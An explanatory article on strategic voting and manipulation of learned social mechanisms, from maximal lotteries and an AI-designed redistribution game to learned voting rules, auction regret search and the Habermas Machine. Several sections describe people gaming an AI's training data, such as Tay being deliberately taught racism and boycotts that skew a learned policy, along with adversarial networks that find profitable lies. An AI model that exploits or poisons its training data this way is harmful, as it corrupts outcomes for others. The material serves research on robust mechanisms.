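Voters can manipulate maximal lotteries too. Brandt, Lederer and Romen note in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* that, by Gibbard's result, no lottery that always elects the Condorcet winner, as maximal lotteries do, can be strategyproof. With the three voters above, a maximal lottery gives each option a one-third chance. If the second voter falsely ranks C first, C becomes the Condorcet winner and is certain to win. The second voter benefits from this lie if they value C more than half as much as B, counting A as worth nothing.

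### The vote in the 2022 study

Koster and colleagues used both escapes. Their players chose between only two policies, and the lottery that followed worked like picking one of the four ballots at random.

A false vote therefore lowers a player's expected earnings. A player who expects to earn 8 more coins in the final rounds under policy A than under policy B loses 2 coins on average by voting for B, because that vote lowers the chance of replaying A by 25 percentage points.

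A majority vote would also have been strategyproof, but a player whose three companions all agree cannot change its result and so loses nothing by voting carelessly. Under the lottery, a careless vote always hurts the player by the same amount, so the researchers have more reason to trust every ballot.

The drawback is that the majority's choice can lose. If every player in the contest with the liberal egalitarian rule had voted independently, with a 54.5% chance of choosing HCRM, the lottery would have picked the minority's choice in about one in five of the groups that had a majority. This does little harm when only four more rounds of a game are at stake, and it gives an outvoted head player some chance of getting their choice. But a country that voted 60 to 40 for a new tax policy would probably not accept a 40% chance of getting the policy it voted against.

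### Playing to influence the vote

Players who vote honestly base their votes on the games they have just played, which other players helped make good or bad. Koster and colleagues told players about the vote before they had played under either policy, so a player could have tried to change other people's votes by contributing differently.

Suppose the head player has 10 coins and the tail players have 6 each. The table shows what they have at the end of a round if the tail players contribute everything.

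| Rule and head player's choice | Head player | Each tail player |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian, gives 10 coins | 16 | 9.6 |
| Liberal egalitarian, gives 10 coins | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian, gives nothing | 10 | 9.6 |

The head player has already played under the libertarian rule and wants it back. Giving nothing under the liberal egalitarian rule costs the head player 1.2 coins a round, or 12 over ten rounds. But the tail players then earn 9.6 coins under both rules, so they no longer have a reason to prefer the liberal egalitarian one. If they vote at random instead of all voting for it, the libertarian rule's chance of returning rises from 25% to 62.5% on average.

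That rule is worth 4.8 more coins a round to the head player, so the sabotage gains 0.375 × 4.8 = 1.8 coins for every round played after the vote. The study had four such rounds, for a gain of 7.2 coins, less than the 12 coins the sabotage cost. With seven or more rounds, the sabotage would be profitable. A policy that lasts for years would give people a much stronger reason to make its trial period go badly, even if everyone voted sincerely at the end.

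Tacchetti and colleagues, who include several members of the 2022 team, concede that a learned mechanism is not guaranteed to resist strategic behaviour. They think it may well be possible to train a participant to disrupt such a mechanism.

### Playing to influence the next policy

Tacchetti and colleagues likewise concede that, during the learning process, someone who expects to live under the next policy can gain by misleading the program that will design it.

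A head player might take part in two training sessions of ten rounds each. In the first, the policy returns 12 coins for a contribution of 10. The researchers then retrain the policy on the players' behaviour. Retraining finds the lowest payout that will keep head players contributing, because the coins saved can go to tail players to win their votes. It lowers the payout to 11 coins if the head player contributed and raises it to 14 if the player refused.

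| Choice in the first session | Profit in the first session | Profit in the second session | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 20 coins | 10 coins | 30 coins |
| Refuse | 0 coins | 40 coins | 40 coins |

This player gains by refusing, even though they would happily have contributed for 11 coins. The tail players in the second session lose coins as a result. If they have 4 coins each and everybody contributes fully, each gets 7.1 coins a round instead of 8.1. They may then vote honestly on a policy that the head player's earlier pretence has distorted.

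One person rarely has so much influence. Suppose the program learns from 100 head players, and the payout rises from 11 towards 14 in proportion to how many refuse. A lone refuser would give up 20 coins in the first session to gain 0.3 coins in the second. But if all 100 refuse, each ends up 10 coins better off. The boycott would be hard to sustain, because each member would do even better by contributing while the others refused. Even so, an association of wealthy taxpayers has a better chance of organising one than strangers in an online game do.

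Votes can mislead the program too if it learns from them, as HCMD-zero did. Under the lottery, a false vote costs the voter only in proportion to the difference between the two policies. If one policy is worth just 2 coins more than the other in the final rounds, a false vote costs half a coin on average, and a fairly small benefit from the next policy could outweigh that.

### Do people change their behaviour to train AI?

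Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested something close to the two-session example. In their study, 213 people played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer, with a rejection leaving both with nothing. Each participant responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6, half from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told about half of the participants that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session.

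These participants rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) than the others did, but the two groups treated fair offers alike. In a second experiment, participants also rejected more of the unfair offers when they expected only other people to face the AI, so self-interest cannot be the whole explanation.

Participants received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen and nothing otherwise. The experiments therefore show that people will distort training data when it costs them little, but not how much they would give up to influence a tax policy.

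The change in behaviour can also outlast the training. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report five experiments with similar results. When they invited people back and told them their answers would no longer train an AI, those who had previously trained one still behaved differently. Researchers may therefore not get undistorted data simply by asking the same people to play again.

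It is debatable whether these participants were being dishonest. Someone who rejects $3 to teach an AI fairness may be expressing a more considered view than someone who accepts it for the money. But simulated players have to predict what people will do once a policy is in force. A program trained on people who were trying to teach it fairness will overestimate how often people later refuse, and it may design its payouts to prevent those refusals.

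People may also adjust their behavior to what they think a system favors. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) found in *AI assessment changes human behavior* that people present themselves as more analytical when an AI is assessing them, because they believe AI particularly values analytical qualities. Participants could therefore distort the data without knowing how the program learns, even in ways that don't help them.

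Language models also seem vulnerable to people gaming their training data, although Tacchetti and colleagues consider the problem peculiar to mechanisms that learn from behaviour and see no direct parallel in language models. Treiman and colleagues recall Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016. Users deliberately taught it to be racist and sexist, and it was offline within 16 hours. People paid to compare language models' answers can also have views they want the model to adopt.

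### Protections in an experiment and in an institution

Koster and colleagues tested HCRM on new participants and used exclusion lists to stop people from joining more than once. Someone who took part only once could not gain from misleading the program, because the next policy would apply to other people. But the researchers recruited on two platforms over about eight months without recording who the players were, so they could not be certain that nobody had returned.

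Other features of the study also made gaming harder. The researchers froze the policy before the final contests, so the players in those contests could not alter it. The training data came from thousands of games, which limited any one person's influence. HCRM had no memory, so players could not build a reputation with it in early rounds to exploit later.

A permanent institution would lose the most important of these protections, because a tax authority can't exclude everyone who has paid tax before. It also most needs to understand the behaviour of the people who will live under the next policy. It could learn from people in another country, who would have nothing to gain by misleading it, but they might respond differently to the same taxes. Freezing a policy for five years would stop people from changing it during that time, but they would know that the next policy would be learned from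 their behaviour in those years.

Secret random sampling would help more. If 100 people know that a program will learn only from them, each has about 1% of the influence. If the authority instead draws 100 records at random from 10,000 taxpayers, each taxpayer has only a 1% chance of being included, so their influence is a hundred times smaller on average. This gives individuals less reason to distort their behaviour, but does nothing about organised groups, because if a tenth of all taxpayers distort their behaviour, about a tenth of the sample will be distorted.

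### Combining reports that may be false

Another approach is to accept that some people will lie and combine everyone's reports in a way that limits the damage. The theorem applies here too, because a program that learns one policy from many people's preferences is in effect a voting rule. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that common methods of training language models on human comparisons amount to the Borda count, even if the developers never meant to choose a voting rule.

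Kleine Buening and colleagues used the theorem to prove that if k people give feedback, a strategyproof method can, in the worst case, achieve no more than 1/k of the greatest possible total benefit. To see why, suppose a dictator values option X at 100 and option Y at 99, while three other people value X at 0 and Y at 100. The dictator chooses X, so the group gets a total value of 100 instead of 399. Most real disagreements are less extreme, but more data would not remove the worst case.

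Their proposed compromise replaces the average with the median. Suppose five people report how strongly they want a policy to be gentle with low contributors, using negative numbers if they want it to be harsh. Their true answers are −2, −2, −1, 1 and 2. The average is −0.4, so a policy that follows the average will be harsh. If the last person reports 10 instead of 2, the average rises to 1.2 and the policy becomes gentle. The median is −1 either way, and nothing the last person reports can make it positive.

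The full method first estimates each person's preferences from their comparisons. It then takes the median separately for each feature of the policy and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable values that fit the data. Estimation errors leave some room for manipulation, but the limit on what someone can gain by lying falls by roughly half when people make four times as many comparisons.

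With perfect estimates, the method amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature, between as much of it as possible and as little as possible. As in any majority vote between two options, participants gain nothing by lying, but the result ignores how strongly they feel. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the method approaches the best policy as the numbers of people and comparisons grow, but they treat people's preferences as random draws from a common range. In a real group, three people who slightly prefer a harsh policy might outvote two who would suffer badly under it.

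Some researchers try to identify and reward honest people instead. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers people who give feedback repeatedly, as drivers do to a navigation app. Existing systems often give more weight to people who have been accurate, but the paper notes that these systems largely assume everyone is honest. Later journeys can reveal whether a driver's report of a traffic jam was accurate, but a vote about how to share money has no correct answer to check it against.

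*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses methods, such as the Bayesian truth serum, in which payments can encourage honesty even about opinions that nobody can check. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. Payments would be especially awkward in a vote on redistribution, because they would change how much money people have.

The median method has its own difficulty with dividing money. It assumes that a policy can have more of one feature without having less of another, but when a fund is fixed, a larger share for one player leaves less for the others. If three players divide 12 coins and each asks for all of them, the three amounts proposed for each player are 12, 0 and 0. The median is 0, so each player gets nothing and all 12 coins are left over.

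## Can a voting rule be learned that resists strategic voting?

Researchers can also use machine learning to design the rule that counts the votes. A learned rule generally cannot eliminate every chance for voters to gain by lying about their preferences, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to learned rules too. But it might make successful lies rarer, less beneficial to the voter or harder to find than existing rules do.

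### From ballots to a winner

A neural network takes numbers as input, so *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (Hornischer and Terzopoulou, 2025) represents each candidate as a row of zeros with a single 1, whose position identifies the candidate. With three candidates, A is 1 0 0, B is 0 1 0 and C is 0 0 1, so a ballot that ranks B first, A second and C third becomes 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 1. The network takes in all the ballots and gives each candidate a number between 0 and 1. Every candidate with more than 0.5 wins, so ties are possible.

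A voting rule treats voters equally (anonymity) if the result stays the same when they swap ballots. It treats candidates equally (neutrality) if swapping two candidates' names on every ballot also swaps their results. An ordinary neural network guarantees neither, because it has separate weights for each position in its input. It might count the first ballot more heavily or favour whichever candidate comes first in the encoding.

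One of Hornischer and Terzopoulou's networks is anonymous by design. It turns each ballot into a list of numbers and uses only the average of those lists, which does not depend on the order of the ballots. To make the network neutral as well, they ran it on every possible renaming of the candidates, translated the answers back to the original names and averaged them. The number of renamings grows quickly, from 120 with five candidates to more than 3.6 million with ten.

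In *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs*, Li, Shah and Giusti (2026) avoided this problem with a graph neural network, which works on points joined by lines. Each voter and each candidate is a point, and the line between them carries the score the voter gave the candidate. The network applies the same calculations at every point, with a label that shows only whether the point is a voter or a candidate. Swapping two voters or renaming two candidates therefore cannot change who wins, and the same network can count elections of any size. HCRM treated its players equally for much the same reason.

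A rule that treats all voters equally and all candidates equally can't always pick a single winner. If one of two voters ranks A above B and the other ranks B above A, choosing A would favour either the first voter or candidate A. Li and colleagues' network assigns each candidate a probability of winning, so it would give A and B a 50% chance each.

Designers can also build in some other principles. Li and colleagues suggest ensuring that a Condorcet winner wins by restricting the network's choice to the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside the group head to head. If there is a Condorcet winner, that candidate is the group's only member.

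### Copying a rule without its principles

The simplest way to train a network to count votes is to have it imitate an existing rule. Hornischer and Terzopoulou generated random elections and worked out the winners under plurality, which elects the candidate with the most first places, the Borda count, and Copeland's rule, which elects the candidate who wins the most head-to-head contests. They trained networks to reproduce those winners.

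The networks were often accurate without being fair. After training on plurality, the network that averages ballots chose the right winners in 95.4% of elections, but it passed a test of neutrality, which plurality always passes, in only 80.5%. Two other designs, whose structure did not guarantee anonymity, often changed the winner when voters swapped ballots.

Hornischer and Terzopoulou point out that the neutrality test is stricter than the accuracy test. For each election, they tried 50 random renamings of the candidates and counted a single inconsistent answer as a failure. If the network had made its 4.6% of errors at random across the renamed versions, about 90% of elections would have failed. Only 19.5% did, which suggests that the errors cluster in certain elections, presumably close ones. A candidate could still lose such an election because of their position in a list.

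Hornischer and Terzopoulou gave the network more examples of equal treatment by adding copies of elections with the candidates renamed. This did not solve the problem, as it improved neutrality no more reliably than adding the same number of new elections. The copies did reduce the need for original elections. In two of the three designs, a network trained on 10% original elections and 90% renamed copies was about as accurate as one trained entirely on originals.

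Building neutrality into the network also seems to help accuracy. Li and colleagues trained their graph network on elections with up to 50 voters and 10 candidates, then tested it on ones with 100 voters and 20 candidates. It matched the Borda count every time and plurality 92% of the time, but it matched the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, only 49% of the time. Li and colleagues proved that networks of this general kind can represent any anonymous and neutral rule, but training won't necessarily find that rule.

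### Training on the principles themselves

Hornischer and Terzopoulou then stopped showing the networks any correct winners. Instead, they turned each principle into a penalty that grows as the network violates it, and trained the networks to reduce the penalties. Besides equal treatment, they looked at three principles:

- Condorcet: if there is a Condorcet winner, that candidate should be the only winner.
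- Pareto: if every voter ranks X above Y, Y should not win.
- Independence: if X wins and Y loses, Y should still lose after voters change their ballots, as long as nobody changes which of the two they rank higher.

Independence is closely connected to strategic voting. In the earlier election with 21 voters, the Borda count elects B with 44 points to C's 38. Six voters rank C first and B second. If four of them lie and rank B last, B drops to 36 points and their favorite, C, wins, although no voter has changed the order in which they rank B and C.

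The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can satisfy all these principles at once, so the aim was to satisfy them as often as possible. The best network averages over both ballots and renamings. Its training used only the Condorcet and Pareto penalties, plus a penalty for outputs with no winner. The table compares it with four known rules in random elections. All five scored 100% on anonymity, neutrality and Pareto.

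| Rule | Condorcet | Independence | Average of all five principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rule | 96.8% | 41.2% | 87.6% |
| Stable Voting | 100% | 43.0% | 88.6% |
| Borda | 95.5% | 37.2% | 86.5% |
| Copeland | 100% | 28.0% | 85.6% |
| Plurality | 80.2% | 28.5% | 81.8% |

Stable Voting, a recent rule based on head-to-head contests, came out slightly ahead of the learned rule. When Hornischer and Terzopoulou repeated the check five times and averaged the results, the learned rule overtook it for two of the four methods they used to generate elections. The two rules seem roughly equal, which is impressive given that a program found the learned rule on a laptop.

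The learned rule is also new, since each known rule chose different winners from it in at least 9% of random elections. In one election with eight voters and five candidates, it elected only candidate A, while 16 known rules gave five other results. The network's numbers for A and its closest rival were 0.51 and 0.49. A losing candidate could get no better explanation than those numbers, whereas anyone can check a Borda count by hand. Hornischer and Terzopoulou acknowledge that their new rules are as opaque as other neural networks.

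They did not test how easily voters could manipulate the new rule. Its independence score leaves many opportunities for lies like the one in the 21-voter election, but it does not measure how often a voter would gain from one or could work out which lie to tell.

### Networks trained to lie

In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025) trained more than 100,000 neural networks, in 26 sizes, to vote strategically under eight voting methods, to test how easily voters could manipulate each method. The elections had 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates, and everyone except the network voted honestly.

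Each network received its voter's value for each candidate and one of six kinds of partial information about the other voters, such as how many first places each candidate had, who would beat whom head to head, or who would win if everyone voted honestly. It then chose a ranking to submit, out of 720 possible rankings when there were six candidates. Holliday and colleagues measured the network's gain over voting honestly as a fraction of the difference in value between the voter's favourite and least favourite candidates. For example, if a voter values A at 10, B at 6 and C at 0, a lie that elects B instead of C gains 60%, and one that elects C instead of B loses 60%. The final score was the average over thousands of elections.

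The Borda count was highly manipulable. Even a small network could learn to gain by lying when given only the winner of each head-to-head contest. The most resistant methods were Minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is the smallest, and Split Cycle. Split Cycle ignores the narrowest victory in each cycle of head-to-head victories and elects whoever has no defeats left.

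The results depended on how voters' preferences were generated. When voters and candidates were points on a map and voters preferred the nearest candidates, even the best networks could not gain by misreporting preferences under Minimax or Split Cycle. In two other versions, sufficiently large networks learned to gain this way under all eight methods. Stable Voting was barely manipulable with 11 voters but more so with 10, because an even number of voters allows exact ties in head-to-head contests, where a single ballot can have more effect.

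Instant runoff, the single-winner form of the single transferable vote, shows the limits of this kind of test. Networks with limited information had little success manipulating it. But Holliday and colleagues also calculated the gains of an ideal manipulator, who knows every other ballot and always finds the best lie, and these gains were larger under instant runoff than under some of the other methods. Much of instant runoff's apparent resistance therefore came from the networks' limited information or limited ability to use it. Networks given the winner of an honest election captured 30% to 40% of the ideal manipulator's gains under instant runoff. With the same information under Minimax and Split Cycle, they gained almost nothing or lost.

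### Training the count against the liars

Li and colleagues trained the counting rule to withstand strategic voters. Their voters score the options instead of ranking them, which gives the rule more information but also voters more ways to lie. Suppose three voters value the options as follows, and the option with the highest total wins.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
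| Voter 2 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Voter 3 | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 18 | 23 | 14 |

If everyone is honest, B wins. But if voter 1 gives B a score of 0, B's total falls to 15 and A wins. The lie increases voter 1's value by two points but reduces the group's by five.

The method uses two networks. The counting network takes in the ballots and gives each candidate a probability of winning. Its score is the expected welfare, which is the average of the true benefit of electing each candidate, weighted by these probabilities. Li and colleagues measured the benefit as the sum of the voters' values (as in the table), the product of those values, or the lowest value among them.

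The strategy network turns a voter's true values into a ballot. Its score is the expected value of the result to that voter alone. Limits on the ballot, such as a fixed range of scores, prevent it from winning just by exaggerating. While the strategy network learns, the counting network's weights stay fixed, and each simulated voter can change only their own ballot.

Training proceeds in four steps:

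1. The counting network learns to maximise welfare with honest ballots.
2. Each voter then has a 20% chance of using a ballot from the strategy network, while the others stay honest.
3. The strategy network adjusts to help those voters get better results for themselves.
4. The counting network adjusts to raise everyone's welfare despite the false ballots, and the last three steps repeat.

In the most important test, Li and colleagues froze the counting network after this training and trained a strategy network against it. They compared the results with those for a counting network trained only on honest ballots, and varied what the strategic voters knew.

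When strategic voters knew only their own preferences, the network that had trained against liars consistently produced higher welfare than the one that had not. When they knew everyone's true preferences, it produced higher welfare in six of nine combinations of dataset and welfare measure. When they knew who would win an honest election, the frozen network did not consistently perform well. The training limited the welfare loss from strategic voting but did not prevent it in any of the three cases.

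The last case may be the most realistic, because opinion polls give voters some idea of the honest result. The learned rule also looks weakest beside existing ones in this case, since the same kind of information hardly helped Holliday and colleagues' networks under Minimax and Split Cycle. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Holliday and colleagues tested a single liar who ranked candidates, while Li and colleagues tested many who scored them. But Li and colleagues compared their rule only with versions of itself, so their results don't show that it resists lies better than existing rules.

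Welfare did stay high in the third case if the counting network kept training alongside the liars. Li and colleagues liken this to a designer who adjusts the rule after every election. That would be hard to accept in a public vote, since people would not know how the next count would work. Voters could also lie in one election to shape the rule for the next. Li and colleagues modelled only single elections, so they could not test for this. They also did not test electorates in which more than a fifth of voters lie, which they attribute to a lack of computing power.

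### When the search for lies is too weak

A rule can be hard to manipulate in tests without being strategyproof, because the search used in the tests may have missed lies that would help a voter. The strategy network for voters who knew only their own preferences had 13,729 adjustable numbers, a small fraction of the number in the counting networks. A larger strategy network might have found lies that this one missed.

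Researchers who design auctions have more experience with this problem. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017) describes networks that take in bids and decide who gets each item and what they pay. Training rewards them for revenue and penalises them for regret, which is the most a buyer could gain by misreporting. If a buyer's true value is v, the other bids are b, and u(r) is the buyer's benefit from reporting r, then

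regret = (the largest possible u(r), given b) − u(v).

A strategyproof auction has zero regret for every buyer, whatever the others bid. Calculating regret requires finding the largest u(r), the buyer's benefit from reporting r, which is hard because there are infinitely many possible reports. The usual method starts with one report and repeatedly changes it in whatever direction increases u(r).

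Suppose a buyer values a painting at £100. The auction would sell it to them for £80 if they bid £100, £85 if they bid £90, and £50 if they bid £60. An honest bid gains the buyer £20. If a search starts at £100 and tries slightly lower bids, the gain shrinks towards £15, so the search returns to £100 and gives a regret of zero. The true regret is at least £30, because a bid of £60 would gain the buyer £50.

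The 2017 paper includes a version that tries random reports, which avoids getting stuck in this way. But random reports become less useful as the number of items grows. If a lie works only when the bids on five items each fall within a particular tenth of their range, a random report has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it.

Training a program to lower the estimated regret can make the underestimate worse, because the estimate falls equally whether training removes the profitable lies or moves them to where the search misses them. An and Du warn that learned auctions can therefore appear strategyproof during training but fail when tested with a stronger search.

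One remedy, proposed in *Auction learning as a two-player game* (2020), is to replace the separate search for each set of bids with a second network that learns to predict the best lie, much like Li and colleagues' strategy network. This saves time, but the estimate is only as good as the second network's predictions.

Another problem is that the usual search follows the auction network's own gradients, so two auctions with equal estimated regret may have very different true regret. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022) tested its new auction network with the lies that worked best against two older networks, and found no sign that the search had underestimated the new network's regret. This check is sensible, but all the lies came from the same kind of search, so it could miss lies that such searches tend to overlook.

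*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret Towards Reliable Regret Estimation* (2026) finds that the standard search systematically underestimates regret. It proposes better starting points for the search and a lower bound on the true regret, calculated from lies about one item at a time. If the search's estimate is below this bound, the search has missed a more profitable lie. The check is weaker for buyers who want several items, because their best lie may involve changing several bids at once.

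Because buyers in auctions pay money, designers can build networks whose structure gives buyers no reason to lie, though this narrows the choice of auctions. An and Du also describe attempts to prove, after training, that a particular auction network is strategyproof, but these work only in restricted settings. Neither approach can work for most voting rules, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that voters can sometimes gain by lying under them. If a search finds no profitable lie under one of these rules, it must have missed at least one.

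### Can language models find the lies?

In a small election, a program can find every lie that would help a voter by checking every possible ballot. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) uses this to build a test for language models. Each of its 600 elections has five voters, three to five candidates and one of five voting rules. The model receives its voter's true ranking and the other four ballots, then casts a vote. The voter never has more than 120 possible ballots, so the researchers could check them all. In half of the elections, no lie would help the voter.

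The paper presents only the test and some baselines, so it does not yet answer the question in its title. In the elections where a lie could help the voter, an honest ballot is by definition never a helpful lie, while a random ballot is one 22% of the time. Random ballots also misreport the voter's preferences in 93% of the elections where lying cannot help. A model that votes strategically should therefore lie when it helps and otherwise vote honestly.

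The plan is to test four models with four sets of instructions, including one that asks for the best possible result and one that stresses honest voting. But it limits each answer to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, which leaves little room to work through a count, so a poor score could again reflect a weak search. An AI agent that can write and run a program could check all 120 ballots in a moment. In small groups, then, difficult arithmetic is no longer much of a barrier to strategic voting, and the remaining barrier is finding out how everyone else will vote.

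### How many honest votes is a lie worth?

*It's Not All Black and White* (Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao, 2025) measures how many other ballots a voter must know before some lie becomes safe, meaning that it might help and cannot hurt. Under plurality, voting for someone other than a favourite is unsafe if the favourite might be one vote short of winning. With 100 voters and five candidates, a voter would need to know 51 other ballots to rule this out. Under anti-plurality, where everyone votes against one candidate and the candidate with the fewest votes against them wins, knowing about 20 would be enough. These figures apply to extremely cautious voters, whereas many people would take a small risk for a likely gain.

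Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, compare lying with a more honest way to gain influence, which is to bring along neighbours who share your preferences. Their measure is the number of extra honest ballots that would always serve a voter at least as well as their best lie. Like Hartman and colleagues' measure, it comes from proofs instead of a search, so it cannot miss a lie. One of their examples, with 13 voters, looks like this:

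| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 (Maya) | A, B, C, D |
| 1 | D, A, B, C |
| 3 | B, C, D, A |
| 3 | C, D, A, B |
| 5 | D, C, B, A |

If Maya votes honestly, D wins the Borda count with 27 points to C's 26. She likes D least, so she falsely ranks C first, which gives C two more points and the victory. C would also have reached 28 if Maya had voted honestly and two more neighbours had honestly submitted the same ranking as hers.

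Under instant runoff, D again wins the honest vote, and the same lie elects C. But Maya would need 12 honest neighbours, enough to form a majority with her, to be sure of a result at least as good.

The Borda count does well here because the number of candidates limits how much a lie can achieve. If there are m candidates and a voter prefers X to Y, an honest ballot gives X at least one point more than Y. A ballot can give X at most m − 1 points more than Y, so a lie improves X's lead by at most m − 2. Each honest neighbour improves it by at least one, so m − 2 neighbours are always enough, however many people vote. With five candidates and 1,001 voters, the Borda count's figure is 3. Berker and colleagues' results give 500 for plurality, about 750 for Minimax and 1,000 for instant runoff.

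This result is compatible with Holliday and colleagues' finding that Borda is highly manipulable and Minimax is among the most resistant methods, because the two studies measure different things. Holliday and colleagues measured the average gain from lying, while Berker and colleagues compared lies with extra honest votes in the worst possible election. Under the Borda count, lying can often help a voter and still never help more than a few extra honest votes would. Holliday and colleagues' measure is probably more useful for a committee with a fixed membership, because members can't bring in extra voters. Berker and colleagues' measure suits a large vote with low turnout.

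The paper's main theorem also limits how well a learned rule can do. If a rule for counting rankings is anonymous and any candidate can win under it, it cannot guarantee a figure below m − 2 for electorates of every size. A program that searched all such rules could therefore match the Borda count on this measure but not beat it.

Matching it would also mean giving up the guarantee that a majority's favourite wins, which many people expect from a vote. Suppose three voters rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. The Borda count gives A six points and B seven, so B wins although a majority ranks A first. Berker and colleagues prove that any rule that always elects a majority's favourite has a figure of at least half the number of other voters. In a large electorate, a single lie can therefore sometimes be worth hundreds of honest votes.

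## How do AI systems that write group statements win votes?

Even a perfect counting rule can only choose among the options on the ballot, but a language model can write new ones. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known system of this kind, the Habermas Machine, which writes statements meant to win the endorsement of people who disagree. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

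Several members of the HCRM team helped build the machine. In both systems, a program searches for the option that simulated voters like best, then real people vote. The machine's options are paragraphs about public policy instead of rules for sharing coins.

### Inside the Habermas Machine

A group of about five people spends roughly 15 minutes on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

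1. Each member privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 group statements.
3. A smaller model, called a reward model, predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
5. The members rank these winners themselves, and the Schulze method picks one.
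6. The members criticise it, the machine writes revised statements, and the members rank those too.

At the end, the members choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

Tessler and colleagues trained the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the reward model on earlier participants' rankings. The reward model gives each draft a score for each member. The larger the gap between two drafts' scores, the more likely the member is to prefer the higher-scoring one. This probability follows the same S-shaped curve as HCRM's vote formula.

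The researchers also tested versions of the machine with parts removed. A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), reports that the simulated election did the most to make the statements popular. The machine therefore wins votes largely by writing many drafts and predicting which one people will prefer.

### Counting the rankings

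Suppose five people discuss the minimum wage. Draft A would raise it to £15 an hour immediately, B would raise it to £15 over five years, and C would leave it unchanged.

| Members | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, C |
| 1 | B, C, A |
| 2 | C, B, A |

B has the fewest first-place rankings, but it beats both A and C head-to-head by 3 to 2, which makes it the Condorcet winner. The Schulze method always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, so it picks B.

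If the majorities form a cycle, the method compares chains of victories. A chain's strength is the number of votes for the winning side in its narrowest victory. Suppose nine members prefer A to B by 7 to 2, B to C by 6 to 3, and C to A by 5 to 4. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 6, and C's direct victory over A has a strength of 5, so A ranks above C. A wins because it also ranks above B, with a direct victory of strength 7 against 5 for B's chain back through C.

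Tessler and colleagues chose this method partly because near-identical drafts don't split the vote. A language model may well write several versions of the same compromise, and under plurality voting these versions could split their supporters' votes and let a less popular draft win.

But the Schulze method can ignore a minority. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical machine that drafts 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. If three of five members slightly prefer the insulting statement, it beats every neutral one by 3 to 2 and wins, however much the other two hate it.

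Chooi and colleagues propose giving every group a veto in proportion to its size. A group with 30% of the members could block a statement if they all preferred more than 70% of the possible statements to it. In the example, the two insulted members make up 40% of the membership, so they need to prefer more than 60% of the statements to the insult. They prefer 99%, so they can block it together, and either of them could also block it alone.

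To compare voting rules, Chooi and colleagues used a language model to simulate 100 voters with different backgrounds ranking 100 statements on each of six topics. They measured how much harder blocking would have to become before no group could block the winner. On abortion, this averaged 0.1 percentage points for a veto-based rule, 1.1 for the Schulze method and 8.7 for plurality. Among these simulated voters, the Schulze method came fairly close on average to choosing a statement that no group could block, but nothing guarantees this for a particular group.

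The same study shows that results can be much worse without a vote. When a language model read 20 of the statements on abortion and wrote its own compromise, the figure was 0.6 points for a mixed population but 23.1 for a conservative one. The veto-based rule stayed close to 0.1 for both.

### Did people prefer the machine's statements?

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 people in 75 groups and randomly chose one person in each group as the mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for every statement that beat the machine's. The other group members saw one statement from each source and chose the machine's 56% of the time.

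The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105 for the human mediators', and people tended to prefer longer statements. Participants still agreed more strongly with the machine's statements after adjusting for length. Separate judges found them clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view. The mediators were amateurs, so the result is weak evidence of how the machine would compare with a professional.

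In three further experiments with 1,692 people, participants chose the statement revised in response to criticism over the original 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether people simply preferred whatever they saw last, the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the later statements came from a version of the machine that had not seen the criticisms. Participants gave higher rankings to the statements that used the criticisms.

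### Did groups agree more afterwards?

Tessler and colleagues also asked participants for their position on each question before and after the session. They measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split 4 to 1 scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person joining the majority raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one extra person joining the majority in one of every five groups.

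In a comparison experiment, reading and rating each other's opinions without a group statement did not change how much 372 participants agreed. But these participants did not talk to each other, so the experiment does not show that the machine works better than a conversation. Opinions also seemed to converge when human mediators wrote the winning statement, which suggests that a good statement matters more than who or what wrote it.

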